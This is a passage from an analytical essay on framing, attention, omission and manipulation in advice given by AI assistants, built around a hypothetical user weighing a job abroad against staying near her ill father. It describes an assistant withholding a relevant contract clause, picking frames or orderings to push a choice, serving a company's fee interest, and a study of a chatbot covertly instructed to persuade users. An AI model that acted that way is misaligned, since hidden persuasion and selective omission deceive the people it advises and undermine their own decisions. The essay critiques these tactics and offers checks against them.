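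Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, suggest a way to keep much of what Bermúdez wants without conflicting preferences. They drop the assumption that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. A person may accept two values and have no principle for deciding between them when they conflict. Their example is the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture, torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. If neither option is better by his own values, one description may lead him to stay with his mother and another to go to war, and neither choice would be inferior.

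This account seems more plausible, and it fits Mara's situation closely. But it doesn't excuse an assistant that picks the description, because a frame can settle an open question just as the order of a list can.

Bermúdez's minimum standard, which Dohrn quotes, is that a person may use several frames if they are "complementary and consistent" and don't rest on false beliefs. According to Dohrn, Bermúdez counts the prophecy as factual for Agamemnon because everyone around him accepted it. Treating a shared belief as fact is too lenient a standard for judging an AI's advice. If Mara's whole family believed that people with dementia don't notice who visits them, a frame based on that belief would still mislead her.

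### When an AI chooses the words

Sher and McKenzie's argument requires only that a speaker use one wording more often when some relevant fact holds, whether or not the speaker intends a hint. An AI's choice of frame can therefore carry information, but what a listener may infer from it depends on why the system is more likely to use one wording than another.

If doctors tend to write about deaths when an operation is unusually dangerous, a language model trained on human writing may do the same. Its "10% die" would then suggest unusual danger, much as it would coming from a doctor. But a model may also adapt its wording to the user, much as the chatbot in Maier and colleagues' donation study adapted its advice. If Mara's assistant wrote "two years out of forty" because her message sounded keen on the job, she can infer from that wording only how her message sounded.

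The company running the assistant might also have instructed it to favour one choice, for instance because the company earns a fee for each job it fills. Sher and McKenzie asked some participants to persuade a listener to choose the certain programme, which made them more likely to describe it in terms of lives saved. A listener who knows that a speaker has such instructions can learn from the framing what the speaker wants.

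Mara usually can't tell which of these explanations is right. She could guess well with an old friend, because she would know how the friend normally talks and feels about her employer. She may also draw the inference without noticing. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to hand over a cup that had started full, and they didn't realise that the experiment was about how they understood the words.

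So Mara should treat the assistant's choice of frame as weak evidence about the job, and ask the assistant directly about anything the frame seems to imply. If "two years out of forty" sounds like a recommendation to go, she can ask whether the assistant means it as one, and why. A reviewer who can see many conversations can also compare how often the assistant uses the phrase when the post suits the user and when it doesn't. If the rate is 60% in both cases, the phrase is no evidence about whether the post would suit Mara.

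### The rival-frame test

To test a frame against a rival, the judge first looks for a situation in which one would be true and the other false. If there is none, the two frames are equivalent. The judge then shows the person the rival frame and asks which option they now prefer, ideally on a different day, because people who have just given an answer may repeat it to seem consistent. If their preference stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on the wording.

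If the preference changes between equivalent frames, the judge asks whether the person took the wording as a hint. A patient who chose radiation after reading "10% die" may have assumed that this was a high rate for such an operation, and a surgeon can say whether that is true. If the patient took no hint, or the hint was false, the judge can give both figures in one sentence: of 100 patients, 90 survive the first month and 10 die. The patient's answer to that sentence is better evidence of what they want than their answer to either figure alone.

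When the frames aren't equivalent, good thinking may lead to a change of preference. The judge asks which features of each description the person considers relevant to the decision. People who have just heard a striking phrase may think whatever it mentions is relevant, so the judge also compares the person's answer with the record of what they cared about beforehand.

### Testing "two years out of forty"

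Suppose Mara leans towards going after she reads "two years out of forty". The phrase correctly presents the job as 5% of a working life. But her father is ill, and if his doctor expects him to recognize her for about five more years, the same two years are also 40% of that time.

The choice of comparison can make a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said they would, but only 29% did when it cost $125. The saving and the drive were the same, and people seem to have judged the $5 as a share of the price.

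| Frame | What it brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Leaving him" | Her father will be without her | She would phone, visit and come back |
| "Two years out of forty" | The job is short compared with her career | Her father may not know her for much longer |
| "Two of his five years" | How much of that time she would be away for | What the job could lead to |

A day later, the judge shows her the last of these frames, and she now leans towards staying. When asked why, she says she had been thinking about how soon she would be back, not about how her father would be by then. Her Sunday calls and the trip to the coast show that she cared about this before the assistant wrote anything, so the assistant's phrase had hidden something she considers relevant. The phrase was also a poor argument for going, since a job that takes up only 5% of her working life might be a small thing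 to give up.

The phrase had also revealed something, because her own words, "leaving him," made the move sound like abandonment and kept her from thinking about the four visits a year and the date of her return. An assistant that only repeated her words would have left that frame in place. The assistant here should have offered both comparisons or asked her which stretch of time she had in mind.

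Mara can now describe the relevant features together. She would be away for two of the five years in which her father will probably know her, visiting four times a year, for a post that may not come up again. If she decides on that basis and her decision holds when she goes back to the shorter phrases, the framing no longer explains her choice. If she keeps changing her mind, her values may not settle the question, as with Sartre's young man. She should then at least know that a phrase could tip her either way, so that she doesn't mistake her latest change of mind for a discovery about what she wants.

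### The objection that no frame is neutral

Bermúdez holds that people always think of an option under some description, so they never choose between bare outcomes. Even "a two-year post abroad" mentions the length and the distance but leaves out the father. If every description is a frame, it may seem unfair to criticise an assistant for framing, and pointless to test one frame against another that is no more neutral.

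But the test works without a neutral frame. Walkers can discover that a mountain only looked taller without finding the one correct place to stand, and Mara could discover that "two years out of forty" hid something by comparing it with another partial description. When two frames are equivalent, stating both comes close to neutrality. The judge can criticise an assistant for offering a single frame when it could easily have offered a rival one that mattered to the person.

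Choosing the rival description is harder, because any option can be described in endless ways and an assistant could pick a weak description to make its favourite look good. A sensible choice is the description that a well-informed friend who favoured the other option would give. Comparing the two descriptions still won't reveal something they both leave out, and noticing that takes attention. For example, "leaving him" and "two years out of forty" both present the choice as going or staying, so she could compare them without thinking to ask whether her father could come too.

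Tversky and Kahneman note that how people frame a choice can affect how they experience its results, in which case adopting a frame is "an ethically significant act". If Mara goes abroad thinking of herself as the daughter who left, each phone call home may hurt more than if she thought of the job as two years away. Lau suggests treating the frame of mind as part of what a person chooses. Mara could then compare staying with going abroad in the belief that she will be back in two years, and ask whether she could honestly keep believing that if her father got worse.

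## Checking what the AI brings to attention and what it leaves out

When the assistant lists only what Mara mentioned, with her father first, everything in its reply is true and already known to her. The list may still change her decision, because people rarely give equal thought to everything they know.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Redirecting someone's attention can improve their judgment. The best-known example comes from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, and Katsafanas (2024) quotes it at length in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*. A mother thinks her son has married a silly, vulgar girl, but she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch suggests imagining that the younger woman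 is absent or dead by then, to make clear that only the mother-in-law's mind has changed.

Katsafanas points out that Murdoch gives no reason to think the mother-in-law's later view of the young woman is more accurate than her first. Impartial observers might have agreed with the first. Murdoch wrote that the mother-in-law is trying to see the young woman "justly and lovingly" as well as accurately. Still, there is good reason to trust the second look more, because the mother-in-law was correcting for a jealousy and snobbery she knew about.

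More attention doesn't always help. Katsafanas's main counterexample is Harriet Gavender, in Murdoch's novel *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine*. Harriet is devoted to her husband and watches her own feelings closely, but she fails to notice that he has been having an affair for nine years. When he tells her, she soon starts thinking about how much he must have suffered. An assistant that kept asking Harriet what her husband needed would have made this worse.

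Murdoch also wrote that the mother-in-law "could not do this thing in conversation with any other person". Katsafanas takes this to mean that her new view is personal, and that other people who thought carefully about the young woman need not share it. An assistant could still suggest that she look again, or ask whether she might be jealous. But if it told her that the young woman was refreshingly simple, she might adopt the description without checking whether it was true.

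### How a preference depends on what someone has in mind

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose a model of how people form them. It has four parts:

- X is the set of options. For Mara, these are going and staying.
- P is the set of properties that an option may have or lack, such as being well paid.
- M, the motivational state, contains the properties in P that currently motivate the person. It is much narrower than Williams's motivational set and can change within minutes.
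- The weighing relation, written ≥, ranks combinations of properties. It stays the same when M changes.

To compare two options x and y, the person looks only at the properties in M. They like x at least as much as y exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes. Someone who ranks a cake's healthiness above its sweetness prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one when they have both properties in mind. If they think only about sweetness, they prefer the sweet one.

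Suppose three properties matter to Mara. W is "gives me the work I want", E is "pays more" and F is "near my father". Going has W and E, while staying has F. She ranks the combinations {F} > {W, E} > {W} > {E} > nothing.

| In mind (M) | Going has | Staying has | Mara prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | nothing | neither |
| E | E | nothing | going |
| W, E | W, E | nothing | going |
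| W, E, F | W, E | F | staying |

Adding "near my father" reverses her choice. She already knew where he lives, so she learned nothing new, and she still ranks the combinations as before. On the standard view, people change their preferences between options only when they learn something. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) developed an earlier version of their model to cover changes that happen without learning. If they are right, someone who only checked the assistant's facts would miss this kind of influence.

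The assistant could also move Mara in the opposite direction. Three paragraphs about the work and the salary might stop her thinking about her father and take her back to the third row. Dietrich and List allow for such crowding out, and cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid ones in the United States. People who think a lot about the payment may stop considering that giving blood helps others.

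In the model, mentioning a property that neither option has can't change a preference. If neither city is by the sea, mentioning the sea won't change which one Mara prefers. But mentioning a property that both options share can change her preference, because properties may interact. Suppose Mara would have a spare room in either city. If she stays near her father, he could move in with her. If she had been undecided, a true remark about spare rooms might lead her to stay.

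Dietrich and List argue that their model makes testable predictions once someone commits to a hypothesis about which states are possible, which situations produce them, or how the person weighs properties. For instance, if nobody can have more than three properties in mind at once, a person can sort options into at most eight levels of preference (two to the power of three). Without such a hypothesis, a judge might be able to explain any choice by picking an M that fits. In Mara's case, the judge could ask her what she was thinking about when she decided, and should ask soon afterwards.

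### Which properties ought to count

The model can't be used to decide whether F should be in Mara's mind. Dietrich and List treat what motivates someone as a question for psychology. Their example is a person who used to care whether food tasted rich but, after having gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy. They treat which properties ought to motivate people as a separate question, whose answer depends on the theory one adopts. If only self-interest counts, her father's loneliness matters only as far as it affects Mara. A utilitarian would count his welfare directly, along with that of whoever gets the job if she turns it down.

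So the reversal in the table doesn't show whether the assistant helped Mara. The last row takes more into account than the others, but adding considerations doesn't always improve a decision. If the assistant added "my aunt would approve", her choice might reverse again. Schwarz compares the model with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysis that represents each option as a list of its relevant properties. Someone still has to decide what is relevant, and an assistant that draws up the list strongly influences the result.

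Mara's Sunday calls and the trip to the coast already give the judge evidence that being near her father belongs on the list. The weighing relation can't replace that evidence. Dietrich and List say it may be only a disposition, which the person need not be aware of. It can therefore rank properties Mara has never thought of, and a judge who relied on it would again be treating every motive as latent.

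### When the order of questions settles the answer

In Dietrich and List's model, the order in which Mara thinks of the three properties doesn't matter, as long as she ends up with all of them in mind. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, describe a decision process where order does matter. To settle a target proposition, such as "going is better than staying", a person first considers some background propositions. They have an initial disposition towards each, which is the answer they would give if they considered it alone. The order in which they consider the propositions is their decision path.

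They accept or don't accept each proposition according to their initial disposition, unless what they have already accepted settles it. In that case they accept what follows from it, even if they would have said the opposite when considering the proposition alone.

Suppose Mara would agree with each of these statements on its own:

1. Going would give me the work I want, and staying wouldn't.
2. If only one option gives me the work I want, it is the better one.
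3. Staying would keep me near my father, and going wouldn't.
4. If only one option keeps me near my father, it is the better one.

If the assistant begins with the first two, she concludes that going is better. When it then raises the third, she accepts it as a fact, but she has to reject the fourth because the two together would make staying better. If the assistant begins with her father, she concludes that she should stay and has to reject the second statement instead. The order therefore determines both what she does and which of her principles she keeps.

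Gold and List explain the disease problem in the same way. People may believe both that it isn't worth taking the risk that nobody will be saved and that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death. Describing the options in terms of lives saved or lives lost leads them to consider one of these principles first, and they may decide before they consider the other.

An assistant could take advantage of that. After discussing the first two statements, it might offer to draft Mara's letter of acceptance, and she might never get to the others.

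The order in which a person considers things can determine their conclusion only if their initial dispositions are "implicitly inconsistent", meaning that some imply the target proposition and others imply its negation. If Mara had believed that the work should decide the matter unless her father needed her, and that he did need her, she would have reached the same conclusion in any order. Gold and List add that some actual way of presenting the problem must also lead the person to follow each order, and that researchers know little about when this happens.

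Gold and List also mention a rule under which people keep their response to the newest proposition and revise something they accepted earlier, so the first item doesn't always decide the outcome. Someone who thinks that way might decide to go after hearing about her father first and the work last. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the order of a list which way it pushed the reader.

The form of a question can also shift attention. Gold and List describe an experiment by Tversky and colleagues on two candidates for an engineering job, each with a score for technical knowledge and one for human relations. When people saw all the scores and chose a candidate, 65% picked the one with more technical knowledge. Others saw all but one score and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally good. Their answers implied that only 34% would have rated the candidate with more technical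 knowledge higher. Mara might also answer differently if the assistant asked what salary would make up for being away from her father rather than which option she preferred.

### Withholding a relevant fact

Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that someone who argues only from true premises can still be manipulative. In Breakey's example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, so she doesn't mention them.

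Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a conclusion, and sincerely believes that it is true and justified. The persuader also knows a fact that the other person might treat as important evidence against the conclusion, and deliberately leaves it out for fear that it would mislead them. Finally, the other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

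Suppose Mara's assistant has concluded that the job is right for her. It has read the contract, which allows the employer to extend the post to a third year, though the employer rarely does. The assistant doesn't mention the clause because it expects the clause to alarm her. If we can say that software has aims and beliefs, the omission meets all five conditions.

Breakey objects that the listener never agreed to such filtering, and that it takes away part of a decision that was theirs to make. It also leaves them with a belief they may give up once they learn the missing fact. Mara might find the clause a week after accepting and wish she had stayed, or stop trusting the rest of what the assistant told her. The assistant would have done better to mention the clause and say how rarely the employer uses it.

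Breakey allows many exceptions. Customers expect a salesperson to praise the product, and jurors know that the law keeps some evidence from them. Someone with two minutes to speak may use them for the strongest arguments, though this excuse weakens as the conversation goes on. Anna could leave out a fact because she thought it would waste time, as long as she wasn't trying to win. Teachers may choose what to tell young children. Speakers may also leave out facts that the listener already knows, because the listener can bring them up.

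Putting some evidence first or framing an argument around it isn't rational manipulation either, so the list with Mara's father at the top doesn't qualify. But Breakey doesn't claim that everything outside the definition is permissible, and the exemption for known facts seems too generous here. Mara knows where her father lives, but that might not affect her choice while she is thinking about the salary. We can reasonably expect Bob to raise what he knows in an argument with Anna, but Mara asked for help with her thinking. An assistant that discusses only the work and the pay, counting on her not to think of her father, has given her very little help.

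What she takes the assistant to be also matters. Breakey describes a person who buys a car from a best friend and assumes the friend will put the friendship ahead of the sales job. When two people's expectations differ like this, rational manipulation becomes possible. Many chatbots are in a similar position because they present themselves as helpers but belong to companies with their own interests.

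The definition also requires a deliberate choice. But a chatbot might leave out the contract clause just because its training favoured cheerful answers, without anyone having decided to hide it. Mara would still be missing the same fact, so the judge should look for what a reply leaves out before asking why.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A field experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of how far a chatbot can change people's views without telling them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the platform for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

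For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one final conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four in five took part.

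The eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point.

One reason for the difference is that openings were rare. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more, 40% of the covert group never came across the subject. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive the argument. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt group. Even so, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

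In the experiment, the chatbot added arguments about a policy that users had mostly not asked about. It didn't reorder or leave out considerations on a question they had brought to it, so we can't infer much from the small effect about how Mara would respond to a list that begins with her father, especially as she raised the subject herself and wanted advice on it.

A smaller test within the same project comes closer to measuring the effect of selection. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed either to present a more positive view or to weigh the pros and cons. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A one-sided answer to a question may therefore have more influence than occasional remarks on another subject. However, the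 positive version could argue for social media as well as omit its drawbacks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of omission.

Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An inserted argument does appear in the transcript, but a reader can't notice a missing consideration without knowing from another source that it belonged there.

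### Three checks for omission

Mara can ask for the strongest consideration on the other side. If a reply leans towards going, she might write, "Given what I've told you, what is the best reason for me to stay?" This works better than asking about downsides, which may only get her a minor one, such as the weather. If the assistant then mentions the contract clause, its first reply left out something relevant. But an assistant that left out the clause once may do so again, so she can also ask the same question in a new conversation without revealing which way she is leaning, or ask a friend who hopes she will stay.

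She can also read the same list from the bottom up on another day. If her answer stays the same, the order probably didn't determine it. If it changes, she may hold principles that conflict, like the second and fourth statements above, and she needs to decide which takes priority while looking at all the considerations on one page. A stable answer doesn't show that the list was complete, because reversing the list can't reveal what was left out.

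Finally, she can compare the reply with a list of considerations she made before reading it, with the most important ones marked. If she didn't make a list, her original message is the next best thing to compare it with. Suppose she listed seven considerations, four for going and three for staying, and the assistant discussed only the four for going. Picking four of the seven at random would produce that selection once in 35 times. There may be a good reason for the selection, such as leaving out minor points, but not if she had marked one of the missing three as the most important.

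An item that appears only in the assistant's reply isn't necessarily a fault. For example, the assistant might have pointed out that Mara's father could come with her, which she had never considered. Mara should ask which of her earlier concerns makes the new item matter. In this case, it matters because she wants to spend time with him. Her own list can be a poor guide too. If the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example had made a list before she looked again at her daughter-in-law, it would have been mostly complaints.

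## Checking whether the influence respects the person's reasoning

An assistant can get its facts right, offer more than one frame and leave nothing out, and still try to get around Mara's judgment. Philosophers have several competing theories of what makes an influence manipulative, and they are easiest to compare when applied to the same tactic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Tonya, who plans to do one thing, and Irving, who wants her to do another. Irving has tried giving her reasons, without success. The entry lists ten things he might try next, including charm, nagging, guilt and threatening to withdraw his friendship. The last is to focus Tonya's attention on something she fears about her plan and heighten that fear so that she changes her mind.

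Mara's assistant might do the same with the scene at the door. She already fears that her father will forget her, and a detailed picture of it happening would make her more afraid. The description of Irving's tactic leaves open whether the danger is real, whether he exaggerates it, and whether Tonya can tell what he is doing. The theories differ on which of these matter.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

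On one theory, manipulators get people to act without engaging their reasoning at all. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice sending viewers out to buy a Coke. Frightening Tonya does engage her reasoning, because she has to understand the danger and work out that changing her plan would avoid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Irving's ten tactics completely bypasses her deliberation. If manipulation had to bypass deliberation completely, hardly anything people call manipulation would count.

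Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators often depend on people's ability to reason. In one example, a presidential candidate who very much doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. The plan works only because the voters can infer that he is like them and see this as a reason to vote for him.

Perhaps, then, manipulators subvert people's reasoning by stopping it from working properly. This explanation fits Irving's tactic much better. Gorin describes officials who want a law that would strengthen their hold on power and enrich their backers. They frighten the public through a compliant media, then present the law as a security measure, and it passes with little opposition. Frightened citizens are likely to give safety too much weight and are less able to assess the law's other effects.

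Massimo Renzo, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, offers a recent version of this idea. He thinks manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to make the person respond badly. The encyclopedia objects that "reasons" could mean several things, including what would be best for Tonya, what morality requires of her and what makes sense given her own beliefs. The reasons that matter for judging Mara's case are the ones she could reach by sound deliberation from what she already cares about.

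Gorin thinks even this approach misses some manipulation. Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To win her trust, he meanwhile gives her only sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She reasoned well throughout and had good grounds for trusting him, but Gorin still counts her trust as a product of manipulation.

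Another of Gorin's characters is a candidate who cares only about global warming. She argues persuasively for whatever policies are popular, wins, and then introduces emissions rules that most of her voters oppose. It is harder to say of her than of the man that she was only preparing to manipulate people when she argued well. Good arguments can evidently be part of a manipulative plan, so an accurate and sensible reply from Mara's assistant doesn't prove that nobody is manipulating Mara.

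At the other extreme, we could count every non-rational influence as manipulation. Irving's tactic would then qualify, but so would wearing a suit to a job interview, since one day's outfit is little evidence of what someone is usually like. Appeals to the Golden Rule would often qualify too, because they involve imagining being on the receiving end. We could avoid this by counting some appeals to emotion as rational, but then we would have to say which ones, which is close to our original question.

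### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works on people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This definition fits framing effects well, because people seldom realise that the wording influenced them. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives, since they can't examine an influence they haven't noticed.

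But people often notice manipulation while it is happening. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, and he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know exactly what he is doing and how it works on her.

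Some defenders of the theory reply that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, even if the influence isn't. Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, hides his by posing as Othello's friend while setting out to ruin him. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention.

Mara can read the scene at the door, feel the dread and know what caused it, but she can't easily see why the assistant chose that scene over an ordinary visit. A hidden purpose would be a good reason for suspicion. Openness would be much weaker evidence that the assistant isn't manipulating her, because it could announce that it was about to frighten her and still frighten her about the wrong thing.

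### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, people have true beliefs and attend to the relevant ones. Their desires should match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

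Iago is the best example. With hints and a misplaced handkerchief, he convinces Othello that his wife has been unfaithful, then makes him more and more jealous until Othello kills her. On this theory, Irving manipulates Tonya if he tries to make her more afraid than the danger warrants, or afraid of something irrelevant to her plan. If she underestimates the danger and he tries to correct that, he is advising her, even if he does it by frightening her.

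In Noggle's account, the ideal settings are the ones the influencer believes are ideal, even if the influencer is wrong. Noggle wanted manipulation to resemble lying in this respect, since someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying. It follows that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this and adds that the racist may be doing something worse.

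That may be the right way to decide whom to blame, but it is less helpful to the person being influenced. If Irving sincerely but wrongly believes that Tonya's plan will kill her, her decision still rests on a misplaced fear. The philosopher Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which it matters whether her fear is misplaced. A judge who wants to know whether Mara can rely on her decision needs that standard too.

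Trickery also doesn't seem to cover every kind of manipulation. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a horrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate. Klenk also describes a politician who makes sexist comments to provoke his opponents. Their anger is reasonable, but it puts off undecided voters, as he planned.

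### Pressure

Mark's threat fits a theory that treats manipulation as pressure. On this theory, rational persuasion puts no pressure on people, coercion puts so much on them that we can't reasonably expect them to resist, and manipulation falls in between. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in 1986, give the example of a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

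This theory explains nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which don't seem to require any trickery. It has trouble explaining Irving's tactic. When he describes a danger that Tonya's plan already involved, he adds no new drawback to the plan, as he would by threatening to sulk, however much he exaggerates. Iago doesn't put this kind of pressure on Othello either. Most writers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works that way.

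*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (Noggle, 2020) argues that trickery and manipulative pressure both lead people to make mistakes, either in what they believe or feel (trickery) or in what they choose (pressure). On Noggle's account, manipulative pressure works only if the person acts akratically, meaning against their own judgment about what they should do. For example, someone who gives in to nagging may still think they ought to refuse.

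Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) defends the Mistake Account, on which manipulation influences people by inducing a mistake. Frightening Tonya could induce two kinds of mistake. She might overestimate the danger, or she might judge it accurately but still panic and drop a plan she thinks is worth the risk.

Noggle himself grants, in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akratic choice will convince people. There is good reason to doubt it, because neither the patient who takes the drug nor Carola has obviously made a mistake. The patient may have sensibly decided that getting on with the doctor matters more than avoiding a few pills, and Carola may be right to eat her dinner if Mark really would hurt himself.

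Still, on this account, the judge can usefully ask anyone who accuses the assistant of manipulation what mistake the reply led Mara to make. She might have overestimated the chance that her father would forget her, or turned down the job in a panic while still thinking she should take it. If nobody can name a mistake, the accusation needs other support, such as evidence of a threat or a hidden plan.

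### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on what manipulators intend and not enough on what they fail to care about. A persuader wants people to change their minds because they see a reason to, while a manipulator just wants the change and uses whatever produces it. A manipulator may give a good reason if it will work, but would give a bad one just as readily.

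This suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen another method if the one they used had revealed no reasons. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support, and to do it because they recognise those reasons. Klenk doesn't limit this to arguments, since a picture or a show of emotion can also help someone recognise a reason.

The theory explains why good arguments can be manipulative, as with Gorin's candidate. It also allows for people who manipulate without meaning to, such as those who sulk or act charming because they are so intent on getting their way. Irving seems guilty of manipulation on this account. He turned to fear only when reasons had failed to get him what he wanted, which suggests that he would have used it whether or not it helped Tonya understand anything. He would have a better defence if he had noticed that she didn't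 grasp the danger and would have stopped once she did.

The theory seems to cover too much, though. Barnhill says that asking someone out in a cute, flirtatious way need not be manipulative. But people rarely flirt in order to help the other person think through whether to accept, so the theory seems to count most flirting as manipulation. Klenk accepts that lovers often manipulate each other, as parents do their young children, but says this can be perfectly legitimate.

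Klenk also requires that the chosen method would actually reveal reasons. Taken literally, this means a conscientious friend whose explanation happened to confuse Tonya would be manipulating her, which is a strange result for a theory about carelessness. These problems matter less in Mara's case. She asked for help thinking about a decision, so an assistant that wrote a frightening scene without caring whether it would help her think has let her down, even if this doesn't count as manipulation.

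### Sunstein on reflective choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover everything people call manipulation. In *Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of his book *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) suggests thinking of it as influence that doesn't respect "its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The book proposes a legal right against manipulation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose.

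In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein illustrates the idea by telling his audience that he spent 15 years on the book and will be so sad if people don't like it that he doesn't know how he will cope. He then points out that he has just manipulated them. His sadness, even if real, is no evidence that the book is good.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), the next chapter of Sunstein's book, gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. It insults people's dignity by depriving them of agency, and it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Neither Sunstein nor most philosophers think it is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision, he may be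 justified overall, but it would have been better to find another way. An assistant that frightened Mara for her own good would need a similar justification, which would be hard to find when she had asked for help and was willing to listen to reasons.

Sunstein's definition shows what is at stake, but it doesn't settle difficult cases on its own. In one of his test cases, a father who wants his adult child to visit says that he raised the child for years, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. If the father is seriously ill, the last remark is true and a good reason to visit soon, even though the appeal sounds like a guilt trip. To decide whether he is respecting his child's judgment, we need to know whether the feelings he appeals to are appropriate.

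### When a fear fits the facts

Making someone afraid can be a way of helping them. Noggle gives the example of vividly describing starving children in Rwanda so that a listener feels sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He says this isn't manipulation, even if it isn't rational argument either. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about graphic warnings against smoking or texting while driving, which don't seem obviously manipulative even when they tell people nothing new. A driver who knows the accident figures but feels nothing may understand the risk less well than one who is frightened.

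An emotion fits the facts only if the belief behind it is true. Othello's jealousy fails this test because his wife has been faithful. The emotion must also be the right one for the situation. In another of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her instead.

Barnhill draws a similar contrast between two ways of making Janice feel guilty. In the second story, she has embezzled money from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should return the money. She feels guilty and does so. Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation. The pressure is much like the pressure over Brazil, but this time Janice has done something to feel guilty about.

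A feeling can fit the facts and still have nothing to do with the decision. Noggle imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, discussing whose family to spend the holidays with. Jill's employer may be about to lay off a lot of people, so she has good reason to be anxious about her job. Jack reminds her of the possible layoffs because she will be easier to bully into visiting his family if she is anxious. Everything he says could be true, and her anxiety could be in proportion to the danger. He is still manipulating her, because her job has no bearing on where they should spend the holidays.

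If the assistant presents the scene at the door as a reason not to go, it makes the same kind of mistake. Mara's fear fits a real danger, but the doctor's estimate is the same whether she goes or stays, so the fear shouldn't count against going. Sadness about the visits she would miss would both fit the facts and bear on her choice.

Guilt is harder to judge. If the scene leaves Mara feeling that her father would forget her because she went abroad, her guilt rests on a false belief. But she may also feel guilty because she thinks a daughter ought to be nearby. Whether that guilt is warranted depends on what she owes her father, which facts about dementia can't settle.

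Noggle admits that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance, or for shame or regret, and he isn't sure there is an objective standard. The judge should therefore be slow to object just because Mara is more upset than the judge would have been. An objection is better justified if her fear depends on a wrong probability, or on an outcome that is equally likely under both options.

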